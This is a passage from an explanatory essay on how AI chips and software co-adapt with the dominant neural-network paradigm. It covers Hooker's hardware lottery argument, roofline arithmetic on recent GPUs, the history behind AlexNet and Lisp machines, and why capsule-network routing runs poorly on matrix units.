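# Hardware and software co-adaptation as a barrier to switching AI paradigms

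## The hardware lottery argument and why some computations run slowly on AI chips

Hardware and software co-adaptation is the process by which AI models, the chips that run them and the software in between come to fit one another, so that each works worse with anything else. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, which are one AI paradigm, or basic way of building AI. These networks are stacks of simple numerical layers with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large dense matrices, which are tables of numbers in which every entry takes part in the calculation. This work runs on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations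 at once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the GPU share of accelerator revenue at roughly 80 percent. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known alternative.

Large neural networks are hard to inspect because nobody can read their trained weights the way an engineer reads a program. Some people therefore hope to use these networks for now and replace them later with systems that humans can check part by part, such as logic-based programs or networks built from modules with known functions. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) proposes fixing each module's function before training, so that nobody has to reverse-engineer a uniform network afterwards. Seol, an independent researcher, blames the economics of GPUs for the uniformity.

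Co-adaptation is one reason such a replacement might fail. A system that people can verify may still lose if each of its calculations costs many times more to run on existing machines. But the chip is only one possible cause. The software for the alternative may be missing or poor, companies may have tied up their money in the installed base (the chips, data centres and contracts they have already paid for or committed to), or the idea may not work very well. The cause affects what a capable AI could change, since cheap expert programming would fix a lack of software but not a bad idea.

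### Hooker's argument

*The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, gave the problem its usual name. The term describes a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Hooker argues that an idea needs a machine that can run it before anyone can show that it is good. She compares this with the happy families of *Anna Karenina*, where many things have to go right at once and a shortfall in any one of them is enough to cause failure. Even an algorithm whose mathematics is complete will make no progress if a single experiment takes a year. Her main historical case is neural networks, which had most of their algorithmic parts decades before GPUs made deep ones practical to train.

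Specialised chips then make it harder to leave mainstream methods. For decades general-purpose processors became faster on a predictable schedule, and almost every kind of program ran faster as a result. There was little point in building a special machine that the next general one would overtake. When those gains slowed, chip makers turned to specialised chips for uses that already had a market. A chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than about three years, so designers favour operations that they expect to persist, above all matrix multiplication. Each new generation of chips therefore speeds up matrix-heavy methods more than methods built from other operations. Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that ran tolerably on ordinary processors but badly on accelerators.

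In the last step, researchers judge the method by its results on mainstream hardware. An unusual method runs slowly on a mainstream accelerator, which limits training and experiments. The results are therefore probably mediocre, and colleagues take them as evidence against the idea. Hooker writes that hardware lotteries delay progress by "casting successful ideas as failures". Fewer people then work on the method and nobody writes tools for it, so it is at a greater disadvantage in the next comparison. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Computer Architecture Today, describe the same loop from the chip designer's side. They add that researchers now routinely recast problems as chains of matrix multiplications to benefit from decades of existing optimisation.

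Hooker concedes that the evidence for her argument is weak, because there are few data points and it is hard to model whether an idea would succeed on different hardware. To show that a hardware lottery took place, one would have to know how the losing idea would have done with suitable chips, mature software and a comparable number of people working on it, and nobody runs that experiment. Hooker therefore shows how good ideas could lose, but not which ones lost that way. A program's slowness on current chips is not evidence that the idea behind it is good.

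A rival reading of the same history is that deep learning won fairly, and that one standard platform helps everybody because improvements to it compound. This reading draws on computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that the methods that win in the long run are those that keep improving as computing power grows. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe this reading in Computer Architecture Today but do not share it, and they worry more about monoculture. They name some candidates that might deserve better hardware, including networks that replace large matrix multiplications with tree-shaped decisions, but none has displaced the mainstream.

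Hooker proposes making it cheaper and quicker to try new combinations of chip, software and algorithm. How much that would help depends on why some computations run slowly on AI chips.

### From the model to the chip

Several layers of software lie between a researcher's idea and the chip. The researcher writes the model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which can multiply two matrices with one line of code and works out the derivatives needed for training. Below the framework, a compiler can translate the model's operations into a plan for a particular chip, often merging neighbouring operations. Kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the accelerator, then do the calculation. Chip makers supply libraries of tuned kernels, and on Nvidia's GPUs these libraries are part of CUDA, the company's system for programming its chips.

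When a researcher multiplies two matrices in PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix kernels, which handles the steps below out of the researcher's sight. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that cuBLAS cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles, for instance 256 entries by 128, using a built-in rule to pick the tile size likely to run fastest for matrices of that shape. Each tile goes to one of the GPU's processors, which steps through the matching strips of the two input matrices and accumulates the result.

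A researcher who invents a new operation has no ready-made kernel for it and must either combine existing kernels or write a new one. When kernels are combined, each typically reads its input from memory and writes its output back. A new kernel can be written by hand or in a language such as Triton, which automates part of the work. Kernel quality can greatly affect speed on the same chip. Nvidia found that cuBLAS 11.0 multiplied matrices with a dimension that was not a multiple of eight two to four times as fast as cuBLAS 10.2, because the older version could not use the chip's matrix units for them.

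A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, is the part of an accelerator that only multiplies small dense matrices. According to Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, a tensor core instruction works on small blocks (4 by 4, for example), and arithmetic that cannot be expressed in matrix blocks, such as adding two matrices entry by entry, runs on the chip's ordinary cores.

Google's version is larger, with a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 256 by 256 on a more recent TPU, according to *How to Think About TPUs* in *How To Scale Your Model*, a 2025 online textbook from Google DeepMind. The chip loads weights into the grid and then feeds in the input numbers. Each cell multiplies the input that reaches it by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the sum down. In the 128 by 128 grid, an input number read from memory once is used in 128 multiplications.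 Control circuits take up very little of the chip because a single small control core directs thousands of arithmetic units. *How To Scale Your Model* notes that this design makes the chip poor at work in which the next step depends on the data.

The grid is efficient only when it is full. MaxText's guide *Customizing model configs for TPUs* recommends making a language model's main dimensions multiples of 256 on Trillium and Ironwood TPUs, because smaller blocks halve the efficiency. GPUs also waste work on partly filled tiles. In one of Nvidia's examples, enlarging a matrix so that it needs 0.39 percent more arithmetic makes the GPU do 50 percent more, because the GPU processes each edge tile in full however little of the matrix it contains. Model designers therefore choose dimensions partly to suit the chip, rather than purely for how well the model learns.

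### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

Numbers also have to travel between memory and the arithmetic units, and the journey often takes longer than the arithmetic. Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations done per byte moved. Write P for a chip's peak speed in calculations per second, B for its memory bandwidth in bytes per second and I for the arithmetic intensity of a program. The roofline rule, which OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* states in this form, is:

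attainable speed = the lower of P and B × I

The two limits meet where I equals P divided by B. Below that point the program is memory-limited, so arithmetic units sit idle and making them faster would not help. Faster memory would speed up the program only below that point.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a current example. Its preliminary data sheet of June 2026 lists a peak of 4,000 trillion calculations per second for dense matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, and 130 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside the matrix units. The data sheet lists a memory bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second, but Nvidia's product page for the finished systems lists 19.2 trillion, and the figures below use the lower number. The break-even intensity for 16-bit matrix multiplication is then 4,000 divided by 19.2, or about 208 calculations per byte.

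Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries moves as much data as adding them entry by entry, but takes far more arithmetic. If each entry is a 16-bit number, which occupies two bytes, the chip moves about 101 million bytes in either case, because it must read two matrices and write a third. Each entry of the product needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, while each entry of the sum needs one addition.

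| | Matrix multiplication | Element-by-element addition |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 137 billion | 16.8 million |
| Bytes moved | 101 million | 101 million |
| Arithmetic intensity | 1,365 | 0.17 |
| What limits it | arithmetic | memory bandwidth |
| Attainable speed, per second | 4,000 trillion | 3.2 trillion |
| Shortest possible time | 34 microseconds | 5.2 microseconds |

The addition involves 8,192 times fewer calculations but finishes only about six and a half times faster, so each calculation takes 1,250 times as long (about 1,090 times with the data sheet's higher bandwidth). These figures assume peak hardware speeds, which real programs don't reach. *All About Rooflines*, in *How To Scale Your Model*, says that Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs usually reach 80 to 85 percent of their claimed peak.

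In practice, a good programmer would seldom run that addition alone, because cuBLAS can add a matrix to the result of a multiplication in the same operation, which saves a trip to memory. Even if a kernel kept everything it needed on the chip, so that memory no longer slowed it down, Rubin's hardware would still limit it to 130 trillion calculations per second outside the matrix units, about one thirty-first of the speed inside them.

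The factor of 31 partly reflects lower precision, because it compares 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit arithmetic. For 32-bit matrix multiplication, which the matrix units handle by emulation, Nvidia lists 400 trillion calculations per second, only three times the ordinary rate. For training with 4-bit numbers, it lists 35,000 trillion, or about 270 times the ordinary rate. A method therefore has to tolerate low-precision numbers to get most of the speedup, even if it consists entirely of matrix multiplications.

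The gap has also grown. Nvidia's specifications imply a factor of about 15 for the H100, two generations before Rubin, and 30 for the B200, the generation in between. The H100 figure uses half the advertised matrix speed, because the full speed applies only to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros. This growth fits the second step of Hooker's argument, since a method confined to the ordinary cores gained very little speed from the H100 to the B200, while mainstream methods became more than twice as fast.

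Some of the advantage of matrix multiplication, however, has nothing to do with history. Doubling the width of two square matrices multiplies the data by four and the arithmetic by eight, so each number loaded from memory is used in more operations as the matrices grow. How To Scale Your Model calls it one of the few algorithms with this property. The property matters because moving data takes much more energy than arithmetic on any conventional chip. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for one access to off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Even a chip designed without neural networks in mind would therefore run large matrix multiplications efficiently. An alternative that uses each number only once or twice will be slow on almost any machine that keeps memory and arithmetic apart, so the hardware lottery does not fully explain its slowness.

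Memory speed also limits the dominant paradigm. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for a single user each step multiplies large weight matrices by a single column of numbers, so the chip reads each weight from memory for just one multiplication. Nvidia puts the intensity of a typical layer at about 1 in this case, against 315 when the layer handles 512 inputs together. On Rubin, an intensity of 1 allows 19 trillion calculations per second, which is less than half a percent of the peak and only six times the rate of the addition above. Companies raise the intensity by serving many users at once, but Patel and Singh point out that the model must also reread each user's stored context at every step, and batching does not help with that. An alternative that uses matrix units poorly is therefore at a much smaller disadvantage in some text generation than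 in training.

### Chips that change to suit the models

Adaptation also runs the other way. Nearly all language models use a network design called the Transformer. Its attention mechanism uses matrix multiplication to score the relevance of each token to the others, then takes exponentials to convert the scores into proportions. Matrix units cannot compute exponentials. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that on Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200, the matrix multiplications for one tile of the calculation take 2,048 clock cycles and the exponentials take another 2,048. The tile involves about 16.8 million matrix calculations and 32,768 exponentials, so one exponential takes as long as about 500 matrix calculations.

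An unpopular method with a bottleneck like that might have stayed slow. For the Transformer, programmers wrote kernels that run the exponentials and multiplications at the same time, leaving so few idle cycles that removing them all would speed up the profiled kernel by only 3.7 percent. Nvidia also changed the chips. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), Blackwell Ultra doubled the speed of the relevant units for key attention instructions, and Nvidia reports that Rubin computes exponentials two to four times as fast as Blackwell, depending on the number format.

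Space on a chip is limited, so such changes can slow down computations that other users need. In Nvidia's comparison of eight-GPU systems, Blackwell Ultra has twice the attention speed of plain Blackwell, but 64-bit arithmetic, which much scientific simulation relies on, drops from 296 trillion calculations per second to 10 trillion. With Rubin, the figure rises back to 265 trillion. Specialisation can therefore be reversed, at least for a field with established customers, which an untested AI paradigm does not yet have.

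Meanwhile, designers keep adapting models to the chips. Patel and Singh trace a series of changes to attention that let parts of the network share or compress their stored context, sometimes with a small loss in quality. They interpret the whole series as an effort to save memory bandwidth.

### A break-even rule

A high cost per calculation does not rule out an alternative, which may need far fewer calculations. A simple rule combines the two considerations. It is an illustration, not a published formula. Let S be what the dominant method costs to run per year. Let h be the efficiency penalty: how many times more one calculation costs for the alternative than for the dominant method on the machines available. Let a be the algorithmic advantage: how many times fewer calculations the alternative needs for the same result. Then:

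yearly cost of the alternative = S × h / a

The alternative is cheaper whenever a is larger than h, before adding the fixed costs of switching, such as new software or new chips.

Suppose the dominant method costs $1 billion a year and the alternative needs a tenth of the calculations, so a is 10. If each calculation costs 15 times as much, h is 15, the alternative costs $1.5 billion a year, and nobody will switch to save money. If someone then writes better kernels and h falls to 5, the alternative costs $0.5 billion a year, with no change to the idea or the chip. A switch that costs $1 billion would then pay for itself in two years.

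The roofline rule helps show how much of h comes from the chip and how much from software. It sets a minimum h that no program can beat without changing the calculation. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* treats a measured speed well short of the roofline as a sign that more software work is needed, possibly custom kernels. On Rubin, a method made of ordinary multiply-and-add steps that never waits for memory would have an h of about 31, compared with 16-bit matrix multiplication at full speed. The same method, written as a series of separate trips to memory, could have an h above 1,000. An AI that writes excellent kernels can try to narrow that gap, but getting below 31 requires a different chip or restating the method as matrix multiplication.

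The algorithmic advantage, a, is much harder to measure than h. An engineer with the right chip and a decent kernel can measure h fairly quickly, but measuring a requires training the alternative until it matches the dominant method at the scale that matters, which is most expensive when h is high. Hooker's missing counterfactual is largely the unmeasured value of a. In these terms, Sutton's bitter lesson is a prediction that a shrinks for most alternatives as models grow.

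"The same result" may also be the wrong standard for a system that people want because they can check it. A hospital or a government might pay more than S for a system it can check. The rule then gives the size of the premium, but not whether verification is worth it.

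## Neural networks before graphics processors

AI has completed one change of paradigm. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements and reasons about them using hand-written rules. Various statistical methods then competed for two decades, and large neural networks became dominant after 2012. Hooker treats the long delay in adopting neural networks as the clearest case of a good idea losing the hardware lottery.

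The main algorithms for training neural networks are decades old. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, working backwards from the output layer by layer with the chain rule of calculus. Gradient descent then uses the result to adjust the weights. Hooker dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. The last date is slightly late, because David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in *Nature* in 1986. That paper popularised the method but did not originate it, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out.

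Convolutional networks look for the same small patterns at every position in an image, so they need far fewer weights than a network that treats each position separately. Hooker traces the design to a 1982 paper by Kunihiko Fukushima and Sei Miyake. LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained such a network with backpropagation (*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, 1989). The network learned the weights in every layer, whereas an earlier system had used hand-chosen values in the first few layers (LeCun, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, 1989). A network of this type did not convince the field until 2012.

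### What a 1989 computer could train

The 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1* lists with a 16.67 MHz processor and 64 megabytes of memory. The finished network misread 5 percent of the test digits. Hooker writes that training deep networks with multiple layers "simply wasn't possible" on ordinary processors. That is too strong, since the 1989 network had several layers and worked, but network size was the obstacle.

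AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million images, about 6,000 times as many weights and 165 times as many images as the network trained on the Sun workstation. If training time grows in proportion to both, the workstation would have needed roughly 8,000 years to train AlexNet. The true figure is probably higher, because AlexNet also went through its images more times. Even with the roughly thousandfold improvement in processors that Hooker estimates for 1980 to 2010, training would still have taken about eight years on one machine.

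Hooker attributes the poor fit between neural networks and ordinary processors to the von Neumann bottleneck. An ordinary processor fetches instructions and data through a single channel to memory and, in the simplest case, carries out one instruction at a time. This makes it poorly suited to matrix multiplication, which consists of many small calculations that could all happen at once. Memory is only part of the problem, because large matrix multiplications have a high arithmetic intensity, meaning they do many calculations for each piece of data fetched. The amount of arithmetic alone made networks of AlexNet's size impractical on these processors.

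### Chips built for neural networks

Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s which argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. By the end of that decade, several groups were building specialized hardware, but none of it lasted.

Hooker lists the Connection Machine (1985), the Ring Array Processor (1989), a machine called Space (1992) and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, and says that their designers favoured logic programming, which suited neural networks poorly. But the Ring Array Processor's designers built it for neural networks. This weakens the simplest version of the hardware explanation, since at least one research group had a suitable parallel machine two decades before the breakthrough.

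Other chips were designed for neural networks from the start. Hooker mentions a 1991 analog chip, which represented numbers as continuous electrical quantities, and HipNet-1 from 1998. She calls both promising but short-lived, because each revision required new custom silicon, which was too expensive to sustain. Intel also made a neural-network chip in this period. The columnist John Dvorak visited its developers and heard that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing", according to The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*.

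Lack of sustained funding was a common problem. No consumer product needed a neural network, so there were no sales to pay for a second and third generation of chip. Meanwhile, computer sales funded ordinary processors, which got faster every year. Government money filled the gap only briefly. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran out.

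There was little shared software either. Hooker argues that researchers had no language well suited to neural networks until Matlab in 1992, and no good set of shared tools until the 2000s. Yann LeCun, the lead author of the 1989 paper, has recalled that people had to write backpropagation themselves in Fortran or C. But his own group had a program called SN, which handled the whole training loop and which Creative Strategies compares to PyTorch. A group with good tools could therefore get results on an ordinary workstation, but most groups had to build the tools first.

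By the late 1990s, machine-learning researchers had "largely forsaken" neural networks, according to a later review by LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, quoted by the chip-design software company Cadence. LeCun stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*.

### Gaming chips and AlexNet

Graphics processors, which came from the games industry, changed this. They draw a scene by applying the same short calculation to many points at once. Matrix multiplication has a similar structure, because each entry of the result can be computed independently. Hooker cites researchers who ran neural networks on GPUs as early as 2004. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) give most weight to a later demonstration by Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford that Nvidia's GPUs could greatly speed up training,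 which they date to 2007.

A 2010 result supports the hardware explanation unusually well. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland set a record on a standard test of handwritten digit recognition using plain backpropagation, the method of the 1980s. They used bigger networks, artificially distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards that made training fast enough to be practical.

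In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. AlexNet won with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. An answer counted as wrong only if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. Koch and Peterson describe the design as nearly identical to LeCun's 1989 network, only much larger. They also find that publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on other methods stayed flat.

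### The 16,000-core comparison

Hooker writes that Google used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats in 2012, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. The original papers support her claim that the later team needed less hardware, but not the numbers she gives.

In the Google paper, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then looked for single artificial neurons that responded to faces, human bodies or cats, and measured how well each one separated such pictures from others. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with GPUs, using three servers that each had two quad-core processors and four GTX 680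 cards. Hooker's figures match one of those servers if its two processors are counted as two cores.

| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processor cores | 16,000 | 24 |
| GPUs | none | 12 |
| Weights | about 1 billion | about 1.8 billion |
| Training time | three days | a couple of days |
| Best neuron for faces | 81.7% | 88.2% |
| Best neuron for bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% |
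| Best neuron for cats | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Score from guessing | 64.8% | 64.7% |

The test pictures differed somewhat, so small gaps between the scores mean little. Le and colleagues also adapted their network to recognise 22,000 categories of object, a step the GPU team did not repeat.

The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented the cut from 1,000 machines to three as good news for institutions short of cash. The GPUs' raw speed does not explain the cut. Each of the 12 cards could do about 1 trillion calculations per second, for a total of 12 trillion. Google's 16,000 processor cores would match that total at 0.75 billion each, which a server core of the time could easily exceed. Google's cluster probably had more computing capacity than the GPUs but used a much smaller share of it.

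Slow communication was one obstacle to training a neural network on GPUs in several machines. Coates and colleagues estimated that a GPU could compute the adjustments to 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but that sending them to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. They used Infiniband, which is much faster, and divided the neural network among the GPUs so that less data had to be sent.

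Kernels were the other reason. In this kind of network each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so the weight matrix is sparse, and the fast routines for dense matrices could not handle it. The team's own first kernel reached 300 billion calculations per second on cards capable of more than 1,000 billion. They then changed the network slightly, grouping neurons into blocks that shared the same patch, which turned the sparse multiplication into many small dense ones. The main kernels then reached between 702 and 885 billion calculations per second, against 1,080 billion for an ordinary dense multiplication on the same card. So by 2013 researchers were already reshaping their models to fit the GPU, a few years before Nvidia added matrix units that favored such designs.

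### Lisp machines

Symbolic AI started with better tools than neural networks. The languages Lisp and Prolog made it easy to write programs that manipulate symbols and logical statements. Hooker reports that AI students had to master at least one of these languages for most of the period up to the mid-1990s. She thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it suited the available languages and machines.

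In the 1980s, companies built computers specifically for symbolic AI. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, names Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments as the best-known makers. Their workstations ran Lisp quickly and came with sophisticated programming tools. The customers mostly wanted to build expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists to tasks such as medical diagnosis or configuring a computer order. Senator puts commercial investment in the field at around $1 billion in 1985.

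General-purpose computers overtook Lisp machines within a few years. Sun and Apollo sold Unix workstations to many more customers at far lower prices, and the Lisp machine companies could not keep up. Lisp gave way to languages such as C, C++ and Java. Like the early neural-network chips, Lisp machines had a small market and lost to general-purpose hardware whose many buyers funded its improvement.

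Expert systems could still run without the machines. They moved to personal computers, and database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products. Symbolic AI declined even as it became cheaper to run, so hardware explains little of the decline. Senator gives other causes, which are faults of the approach itself, at least in the form it took then: the systems became unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, they could not learn, and specialists had to write and maintain the rules by hand at great expense.

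The two paradigms also shared some tools. LeCun's group wrote its 1989 network in Lisp and trained it on a Sun workstation.

### Chips, data or better methods

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has said that "our current revolution in deep learning has been enabled by hardware." MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019) reports his argument that the algorithms and the use of large labelled datasets both came first, so only the chip was missing. Nvidia sells the chip and so has a commercial interest in this explanation. The order of events is also less clear than Dally suggests, because the earliest GPU experiments came about five years before ImageNet, a large labelled dataset that researchers released in 2009.

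LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) credits deep learning's success to better methods, larger datasets, cheap computing on GPUs, and open-source software. In the 1980s and 1990s, nobody could gather millions of pictures from the internet, and labelling them would have cost too much. ImageNet's creators later paid online workers to label its pictures. Koch and Peterson argue that before then, no method had enough data or computing power to clearly outperform the others, so neural networks and two families of statistical methods, support vector machines and Bayesian models, were all reasonably competitive.

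In a small experiment in 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt the 1989 network and tested the effects of later training methods and more data. Koch and Peterson quote his finding that little had changed since 1989 except size. The rebuilt network trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, instead of three days. The original digits were lost, so he used similar ones, and the network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images. Later training methods cut the mistakes to 32 with the same network and the same amount of data. Seven times as much data, without the new methods, cut them only to 54. Using both cut them to 24.

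The improved methods needed about four times as much computation, or some 12 days on the 1989 workstation. A researcher who had known them could have used them at once, so for handwritten digits the obstacle was not knowing them. But slow machines also made the methods harder to discover. At three days per run, one workstation can test about 120 ideas a year, while the laptop can test more than 900 a day. Faster chips helped people find better methods, so better methods and better hardware are only partly competing explanations.

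A faster chip does not help every network. The same small program ran more slowly on an A100, a data-centre GPU, than on the laptop's processor, most likely because it handled one tiny image at a time and left the GPU almost idle. A researcher in 1989 with a modern GPU would have needed a larger network and a program that processed many images together to benefit from it.

At the other extreme, Coates and colleagues used their GPUs to train a network of 11 billion weights on the same unlabelled pictures. Its best neurons did worse than those of the smaller network, scoring 86.5 percent on faces, compared with 88.2, and 69.4 percent on cats, compared with 73.0. Coates and colleagues concluded that they had not yet found algorithms that could make use of such a large network. AlexNet had far fewer weights and used two graphics cards, but it was trained on labelled pictures.

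The evidence best fits a joint explanation, in which neural networks needed both GPUs and large labelled datasets. Such datasets would have been useless to neural networks on the processors of 1989, and GPUs without them gave modest results. In terms of the break-even rule, GPUs reduced the efficiency penalty, while more data increased the algorithmic advantage, because rival methods could not reach the same accuracy for any amount people were willing to spend. Koch and Peterson say that other families of methods could not exploit GPUs or large datasets to the same extent. That may be a real weakness of those methods. But nobody put comparable effort into adapting them to GPUs, so they may instead have lost a hardware lottery of their own in 2012.

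Deep learning also had unusually cheap hardware. Video gamers had paid for the GPU's development over many years, so a university group could try deep learning on two graphics cards from a shop. The neural-network chips of the 1990s may have suited the work better, but their makers had to recover the whole cost from a market that did not yet exist. Existing investments were also little obstacle to neural networks, since the statistical methods they displaced ran on ordinary computers that laboratories went on using. A challenger today would have to compete with an installed base worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could get its hardware as cheaply only if some other industry already buys chips that happen to suit it.

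## Capsule networks

Hooker uses capsule networks as a modern example of an idea held back by its tools. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google published this image-recognition design in 2017. Capsule networks are neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so they depart from the mainstream much less than logic-based programs do. They appealed to people who wanted networks they could inspect, because each capsule was supposed to represent one identifiable thing in the picture.

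*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) defines a capsule as a group of neurons that together output a vector, or list of numbers, describing an object or part of an object. The vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that the object or part is present. Its direction encodes pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke.

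Convolutional networks handle changes in position well, but they need extra detectors or training images to cope with rotations and new viewpoints. Capsules are meant to avoid this need by learning how parts relate to wholes. The pose of a nose implies the pose of the face around it, and the relation between the two stays the same when the camera moves. A matrix of learned weights can therefore convert one pose into the other from any viewpoint.

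### Routing by agreement

A nose belongs to one face, so the network must work out which higher capsule each lower capsule belongs to. Sabour and colleagues do this with a procedure called routing by agreement, which runs afresh for every image:

1. Each lower capsule i multiplies its vector u_i by a weight matrix W_ij to predict the vector of each higher capsule j. Call the prediction p_ij.
2. Every pair has a score b_ij, which starts at 0. A softmax turns the scores into shares: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik). The shares of one lower capsule add up to 1 across the higher capsules.
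3. Each higher capsule adds up its predictions, weighted by the shares: s_j = Σ_i c_ij p_ij.
4. A "squashing" function shortens the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction: v_j = (|s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²)) × (s_j / |s_j|).
5. The dot product of p_ij and v_j measures how well the prediction agrees with the result. The network adds it to b_ij and returns to step 2.

Suppose one lower capsule detects a loop and another a vertical stroke, and two higher capsules represent the digits 9 and 6. Both lower capsules predict the pose vector (1, 0) for the 9. For the 6, the loop capsule predicts (0, 1) and the stroke capsule predicts the opposite, (0, −1). In the first round, each lower capsule sends half of its output to each digit. The weighted predictions for the 9 add up to (1, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.5, 0), while those for the 6 cancel out. Both lower capsules' scores for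 the 9 therefore rise from 0 to 0.5, and the softmax raises the 9's share of their output to 0.62.

| Round | Share sent to the 9 | Share sent to the 6 | Length of the 9's vector | Length of the 6's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |

Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds.

### Why routing suits matrix units badly

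Their network for handwritten digits has 1,152 lower capsules of 8 numbers each and 10 higher capsules of 16 numbers each, one per digit. Each image requires 11,520 predictions, one for each pair of lower and higher capsules, and each prediction has its own 16 by 8 weight matrix. A GPU can process many images together, so each matrix multiplies many vectors at once. But the matrices are too small to fill a grid such as a TPU's, which is 128 by 128. The prediction step also turns 9,216 numbers per image into 184,320. If the chip writes these results to memory as 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic intensity cannot exceed about 7.6 calculations per byte, however many images it processes together. Nvidia's Rubin GPU needs about 208 calculations per byte to reach its full matrix speed.

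The later steps fit even less well. Processing many images together does not help, because both the shares and the predictions differ from image to image. The weighted sum uses each number in a prediction for one multiplication and one addition, so its intensity is about 1. The softmax and the squashing function need exponentials, square roots and divisions, which matrix units cannot do. The rounds must also run one after another.

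Attention in the Transformer also uses a softmax to compute shares from the data, and Sabour and colleagues describe routing as a kind of parallel attention. But attention gives each token a single content vector, which goes to every destination, so the weighted sums for all tokens form one product of two matrices. Routing uses a separate prediction for every pair of capsules, so its sums cannot be combined in this way.

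Routing also takes more arithmetic than attention. According to *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023), a routing layer with n capsules of d numbers needs on the order of n²d² calculations, while attention needs n²d + nd². For 1,000 capsules of 16 numbers, routing needs about 16 times as many. No chip or compiler can remove these extra calculations, because the routing method itself requires them.

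The mismatch disappears if the shares are fixed. When every share is one tenth, the sums for all ten digits become one multiplication of 9,216 inputs by a 9,216 × 160 matrix, and the possible arithmetic intensity rises from 7.6 to about 157. Without routing, a capsule layer is an ordinary dense layer followed by squashing.

### Barham and Isard's experiments

The best-known complaint about software for capsules is in Barham and Isard's *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). They were working with convolutional capsules, which slide a small window across the image like an ordinary convolutional network but apply a matrix where that network applies a single weight. They ran into trouble on GPUs and TPUs, but not on CPUs. A blog post by acolyer with the same title describes their experiments.

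Standard libraries had no kernel for this operation, but compilers such as PlaidML and Tensor Comprehensions could generate one. Facebook (2018) had released Tensor Comprehensions so that researchers could write an operation as a formula and get a working kernel in minutes, instead of days or weeks. The compiler searches for a fast kernel by generating many candidates, timing them on the GPU, and combining features of the best ones over several generations.

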